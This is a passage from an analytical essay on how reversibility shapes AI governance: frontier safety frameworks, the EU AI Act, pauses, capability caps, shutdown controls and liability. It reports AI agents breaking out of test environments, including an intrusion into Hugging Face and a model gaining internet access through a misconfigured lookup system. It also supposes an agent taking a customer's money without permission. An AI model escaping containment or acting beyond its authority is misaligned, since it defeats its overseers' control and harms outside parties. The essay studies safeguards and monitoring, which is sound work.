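How much effort each approach deserves depends largely on how far developers can trust preference training. If it reliably produced agents that stopped to ask before acting, hard limits would mostly cause delay. The benchmarks from 2026 give little reason to rely on preference training yet, at least for actions such as payments and deletions. For a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, tests of correctness are probably enough.

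### Why reversible injustice needs its own standard

Suppose the bank discovers the discrimination after six months. It offers loans to the 150 people it should have approved and reimburses them for any extra interest they paid. The bank has done well if we judge it by irreversible outcomes, and it could discriminate again the next year, repair the damage again and still have a good record.

Permanent losses can't fully explain why the refusals were wrong. A family may have lost the house it wanted to another buyer, and that matters for compensation, but the bank would also have wronged an applicant who had already decided not to buy. Six months of unfair treatment can never be taken back, but the same is true of the afternoon that Sunstein's tennis player spent on court. A regulator who called actions irreversible on that basis could no longer pick out the few that need special precautions.

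A reversible refusal may not be reversible for everyone, either. If the bank reconsiders only when people complain, and a third of the 150 do, the other 100 never get their loans. They are likely to be the people with the least time, money or confidence to argue with a bank. The bank could reduce this problem by reviewing every refusal without waiting for appeals.

Preference alignment doesn't supply the missing standard by itself. If most raters belong to the favoured group and care more about low interest rates than about the refusals, training on their choices could make the discrimination worse. A correctness test can enforce equal treatment, but only after somebody has written it into the rules and chosen how to measure it. The bank could aim for equal approval rates among people who are equally likely to repay, or for equal approval rates overall. These goals can conflict if the groups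 differ in income, and we can't determine which is fairer by testing.

Whether someone had the right to do something is also separate from whether it can be undone, so Waghmare and Sufi say that their ratings can't replace rules on authorisation. Suppose a bank's agent takes £1,000 from a customer's account without permission, uses it to cover the bank's shortfall and returns it with interest overnight. Her balance is slightly higher and she has no identifiable loss, but the bank had no right to take her money.

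## How laws and company rules use reversibility

Reversibility matters more when lawmakers and companies decide how early to intervene than when a rule forbids an act outright. A bank, for example, may not secretly borrow a customer's money, however quickly it pays it back. Lawmakers and companies can choose which risks to track, require permission before a developer takes the next step, limit how fast the developer proceeds, stop a system already in use, or make somebody pay for harm afterwards. Intervening early can prevent losses that money can't repair, but it means deciding with less knowledge of what the system will do.

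### Choosing which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- The risk is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability behind it.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
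- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Three areas met all five in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

The "or" in the last criterion means that a sudden attack can qualify even if the victims can later restore everything they lost, while slow harm qualifies only if nobody could remedy it. The criterion therefore tends to leave out growing dependence on AI, which people can remedy for most of the time it is building up. The tax office's loss of skills might have met the criterion once the last assessor had gone, but by then tracking would have been too late to help. Tests of a model also can't easily measure how much its customers depend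 on it.

The severity criterion excludes many permanent harms to individuals. If an agent emails patients' records to strangers, the patients will never get their privacy back, but the leak doesn't injure thousands of people. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below that level of severity.

Persuasion is also outside the framework. OpenAI handles it through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). After an investigation, OpenAI can close the accounts behind an influence campaign, but it can't undo the campaign's effect on an election that has already taken place.

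Legal requirements have partly filled this gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after deployment to work better than testing before it. Monitoring may work better for a hosted model, but the developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own machines.

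These criteria may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its model Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber skills (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training safeguards. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to separate "instantaneous" from "irremediable", because backups and quick detection help against a sudden attack whose effects can be repaired but do little against a slow, irreparable loss.

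The European Union's AI Act makes reversibility a factor in deciding which uses of AI need extra rules. The Act lists "high-risk" uses, such as judging whether somebody is creditworthy, and the European Commission can add others. Article 7(2) gives eleven factors for the Commission to consider, including whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it. Under the same provision, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible.

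Under this provision, the bank that discriminated and then repaid everyone couldn't call its refusals easily reversible just because it later approved the loans, since discrimination violates a fundamental right. But the rule also departs from the ordinary meaning of "reversible". If a chatbot's bad advice gives somebody a headache that passes within a few hours, the harm to health still isn't "easily reversible". The effect of this is limited because reversibility is only one of eleven factors. Another is whether existing law offers effective redress, but the Commission must leave out claims for damages when assessing it, so a right to sue for money doesn't count as a reason to keep a use off the list.

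### Permission before the next step

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level it needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for the "Critical" level.

It makes sense for permission requirements to start before a model is released. A developer can delete an unreleased model, but it can't undo a theft of the weights or everything an agent does after escaping from a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a rule that applied only to public releases would have come too late.

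OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's progress. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. The model has to pass a safety review before each new stage.

The stages differ in how much people would have to repair if something went wrong. During research, frontier models train without live internet access on virtual machines that engineers can wipe. OpenAI also sets its strongest models to look for ways out. In internal use, a model may have access to the wider internet, the company's code and its staff's messages, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Engineers can restore code, but they can't undo the leak of a message. After public release, a mistake can affect customers outside the company.

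OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, about how dangerous something is. Other safety-critical industries already use them.

In a safety case for a training run, a developer might argue that the agents can't harm anyone outside the company. To support that, it could try to show that no network route leads out, that monitors would notice an attempt to find one, and that staff could stop the agents in time. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then ask what happens if one is false, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the system is secure.

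One obvious weakness of the method is that a developer can't provide evidence about a route it hasn't thought of. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a badly configured part of the system that looks up web addresses. Requiring evidence might have led somebody to test that system, or the safety case might have included the mistaken belief that it was secure. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants is hard, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

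Who reviews the evidence also matters. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Outsiders may find problems that staff have missed or have reason to play down, but they only advise OpenAI's leaders, who still decide whether to continue.

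OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company can reverse this decision by releasing the model later, whereas it could not have undone publication of the weights. In the meantime, potential customers cannot use the model, and OpenAI still has to protect the weights from theft and control what its own staff do with the model.

Permission to deploy a model can also lapse. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI must record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. If someone finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards, as researchers did with Fable 5, the company can suspend the model while it improves the safeguards.

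### Pauses under competition

OpenAI has twice paused some of its most advanced training. In August 2026 it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After the escape of 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

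A pause keeps an agent from doing new damage in training while engineers fix the fault, but it doesn't undo earlier damage. It is a good example of a corrigible decision because the company can end it at any time, so a mistaken pause delays training by a few days. The company may also end it before the problem is solved, especially if a rival is about to release something better.

If a developer leads its nearest rival by four months, an 11-day pause uses up about 9% of the lead and a six-week pause about 35%. Permanent safeguards also slow a developer down. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If that applied to a whole training run, a run that would take 100 days without monitoring would take 120 on the same chips, and a rival that skipped the monitoring would gain 20 days.

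Competitive pressure can weaken a company's promise to pause. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it removed the unconditional pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. But developers have the strongest reasons to cut corners when the race is closest, and if all of them adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause then, because none would have a significant lead.

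OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to match competitors, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

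Companies can also pause without having promised to. Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch. A voluntary delay provides as much time for safety work as a promised one of the same length, but rivals can rely on a binding promise when deciding whether to slow down themselves.

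Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers are each deciding whether to pause. Pausing costs a developer 1 in idle machines, and customers worth 4 move to its rival if the rival continues. Each pause also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 3 to each company.

| | The rival continues | The rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer continues | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| The developer pauses | 3 − 1 − 4 = −2 | 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 |

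The developer is better off continuing no matter what the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both continue and each gets 0, although each would get 5 if they both paused. An agreement would help both, but only if each could tell whether the other was keeping it.

### A common limit on capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an agreement of this kind, with limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. Pachocki didn't say what the initial limit should be or when it should start (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

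In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each agreed threshold. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what their models do.

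The proposal is partly about reversibility. Altman and Brockman think that even a system aligned with human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. People might then be unable to tell that it had made a mistake, let alone correct it. A limit would keep AI within the range where people can still do both. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which a regulator raises when good news about the technology arrives. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers would raise the limit by improving their safeguards.

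For such an agreement to work, developers have to measure capability in the same way. OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

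InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges these numbers are hard to compare between companies. One difficulty is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a 100-word passage the same overall probability, meaning they predict it equally well. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, and the other divides it into 200 tokens, the second will have a perplexity of 4 and look far more capable. Developers could fix this by measuring prediction per character, though they would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

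A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki accepts. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable by letting it think for longer, so the other tests would have to detect this. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. A common limit would reduce that disadvantage, which is a good reason for a company to want one. A leading developer would also benefit from having all its rivals stop at a limit it helped set. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Unless that is settled, each company would face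 the same choice as in the table above, and the one that secretly exceeded the limit would gain the most.

### Stopping a system already in use

Since the July breach, OpenAI has built what it calls a Control Room. According to IT之家, the Control Room can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a separate off switch for every experiment.

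Thirty-five seconds is fast for one agent, but less so for many. If 1,000 agents each take one action every five seconds, they will take 7,000 more actions before they stop. The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody gives the instruction to stop, so a faster switch alone would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI noticed the breach late.

Governments can also order a company to stop offering a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and discuss its concerns with the provider. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is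 higher.

The Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Withdrawal stops a system still in the supply chain from reaching new users. Recall applies to systems that users already have, and can mean returning the system, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act defines these terms for AI systems, but the same distinction makes sense for models.

For a hosted model, the provider can do both by refusing requests from the EU. This should be easier than obeying the American order against Claude Fable 5, which depended on users' nationality. A provider can use a billing address or an internet connection to estimate a customer's location, although some people will disguise theirs.

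For downloaded weights, "return" means little because a person who sends back a file can keep a copy. The developer also can't disable a model on somebody else's computer, so the remaining option is to take the model out of service. The developer can warn the users it knows, and national authorities can act against businesses that use the model in products covered by the Act. A recall could therefore end most visible, commercial use of a model but leave almost all criminal use untouched, so, like a safety patch, it would do more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse.

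Export controls apply when something is about to cross a border. A government can refuse a licence for a shipment of chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies make. It can also restrict foreigners' access to a hosted model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule didn't cover published weights, which was realistic because a licence can't control a file that anyone abroad can already download.

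Chip controls still have some effect on published models, since people need hardware to run them. A government that restricts the supply of chips can limit how many copies run at once, though not how many exist. But it has little control over chips it has already let out of the country, and anyone who needs only a few hours of computing can rent it elsewhere.

In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes an emergency shutdown power. Any such power would work best on hosted models and on agents that depend on them. Officials using it would need to know which hospitals and payment systems would stop along with the model. A law could make the power safer to use by requiring large customers to keep a tested fallback. It could also make mistaken orders easier to reverse by having each order expire after a few weeks unless a court or another body renewed it. The order against Fable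 5 lasted 18 days, but nothing in its legal form guaranteed that it would be so short.

### Paying afterwards

Liability works best when money can make up for a loss. If a shop's AI agent charges a customer twice, the customer can prove it, the shop can afford to repay her, and the money puts her back where she was. Knowing it may have to pay also gives the shop a reason to be careful, so no official has to decide in advance how its agent should work. Good systems can go into use straight away, and society pays legal costs only when something goes wrong.

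Each part of the process for compensating victims can fail with AI. A victim may be unable to show that a chatbot's answer caused her loss. The person who misused an open-weight model may be anonymous, and a court may decide that the developer isn't responsible for what a stranger did with an altered copy. Liability rules also don't cover some losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and allows compensation for injury, damaged property and some destroyed data. But privacy violations and discrimination alone don't create liability under the directive, so the clinic's patients and the bank's applicants would need other laws.

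Liability also fails to deter when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer has assets of £1 billion and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing a £100 billion disaster.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | £100 billion | £1 billion |
| Expected loss each year | £1 billion | £10 million |
| Yearly gain from halving the risk | £500 million | £5 million |

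A company that can't pay for all the harm it may cause has too little reason to prevent it, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". A safeguard that halves the risk for £50 million a year would therefore be well worth buying for society, but not for the developer. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would charge careless developers more, but no insurer could pay for the very largest disasters.

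The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could deal with part of this gap in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court could add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer had risked. In the example, the expected loss beyond the developer's assets is 1% of £99 billion, or £990 million a year. If such an accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, the court would have to add £9.9 billion to the damages, almost ten times what the company owns. The idea works better if such accidents are common. If one happened every year, damages of £990 million would be enough, and the developer could just about pay them.

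Public authorities can also sue before a catastrophe. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are still allegations. If the state wins, OpenAI may be more careful with later models, but no judgment can make Hugging Face's private data secret again.

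After human extinction, there would be no claimants and no courts, so a developer that caused it would never pay damages. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers no additional reason to avoid causing it.

### Moving from remedy to prevention

Duseja proposed in 2026 that the law should aim to prevent irreversible losses rather than remedy them afterwards. Under this proposal, courts could still deal with double charges after they occur, but a developer whose system might cause an irreversible loss would have to prevent it.

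This is the right place for the law to change methods, because compensation is a reasonable substitute for safety only when the money would leave the injured person about as well off as before the injury. Drawing the line here also doesn't require lawmakers to decide whether AI in general is dangerous, since the same model could fall on either side of it depending on the use.

It is hard to decide when restoration has failed. A vague threshold could block useful systems, because almost any system used in medicine, transport or policing might cause a loss that nobody can restore. Suppose doctors at a group of hospitals miss 30 out of every 1,000 strokes. With software that reads brain scans, they miss 20, including five they would have caught if the software had not wrongly reassured them. The software therefore prevents 15 missed strokes and causes five. A regulator who forbids anything that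 might cause permanent disability would have to ban it, which would spare those five patients but leave the other 15 with missed strokes.

A vague rule also favours companies with good lawyers. A small firm may give up on its product if it can't tell whether the rule applies, while a large one can argue for years that its product's effects are reversible.

Lawmakers could make the threshold clearer by stating what must remain restorable, how quickly it must be restorable, and how large and likely a loss must be before the duty applies. They could also tell regulators to compare a system with what would happen without it, which would allow the stroke software. Any figure will be somewhat arbitrary, since an accident that kills 51 people is not morally different from one that kills 50, but developers can at least plan around a number.

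A rule can also prevent irreversible harm without banning the system. The insurer that uses AI to assess cancer treatments could let the system approve requests immediately but require a doctor to decide every refusal. The duty then applies only to the step that may be irreversible, and the rest of the system can stay as fast as before. This answers much of the objection for hosted models and agents, but it doesn't help with published weights, because publishing them is the irreversible step.

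### One model released in three ways

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at writing software and finding software flaws. The developer could offer the model as a hosted chatbot, use it in an agent that pays a shop's suppliers, or publish its weights.

| | Hosted chatbot | Agent with payment rights | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone withdraw it? | Yes, the provider can | Yes, and the shop can also block its access to the bank | No |
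| Can anyone repair the harm? | Often, but not if somebody has acted on bad advice and can't go back | Usually, if staff notice before the money has moved on | Depends on what users do, and some attacks could kill |
| Which safeguard matters most? | Monitoring after release | Limits on each payment | Tests before release |
| Would liability work? | Sometimes, if the user can prove the cause | Usually, because losses are financial and capped | Rarely, because the culprit may be anonymous and the loss too large |

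The developer can release the chatbot in stages, starting with a small group, and keep the previous version ready for a rollback. It also needs classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and it should look for slow effects, such as dependence, that users may not complain about. The rules on stopping provide most of the protection in this case, as long as someone monitors the chatbot.

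The agent needs tighter permissions because it acts before anyone reads its answer. The shop could limit it to £200 per payment and £5,000 a day, and make it wait 24 hours before paying a new supplier. If staff check the account every morning, a fault will usually cost no more than £5,000 before someone finds it, a loss the shop could recover, insure against or absorb. These limits belong in the bank's software, where the agent can't change them. If the agent can also email suppliers' bank details, the shop needs a separate rule for that, because payment limits don't keep those details secret.

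The safety of the open-weight release depends on what the developer does beforehand. The developer should first run a worst-case test on an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered model writes good software but adds little to what attackers can already download, the case for publishing is strong, and a rule that blocked publication merely because it is irreversible would be a bad rule. If the altered model can break into well-defended networks that no downloadable model can, the developer should host the model for now instead of releasing the weights. It can reconsider in six months, when defenders have had time to fix the flaws the model finds, although another company may have published a similar model by then.
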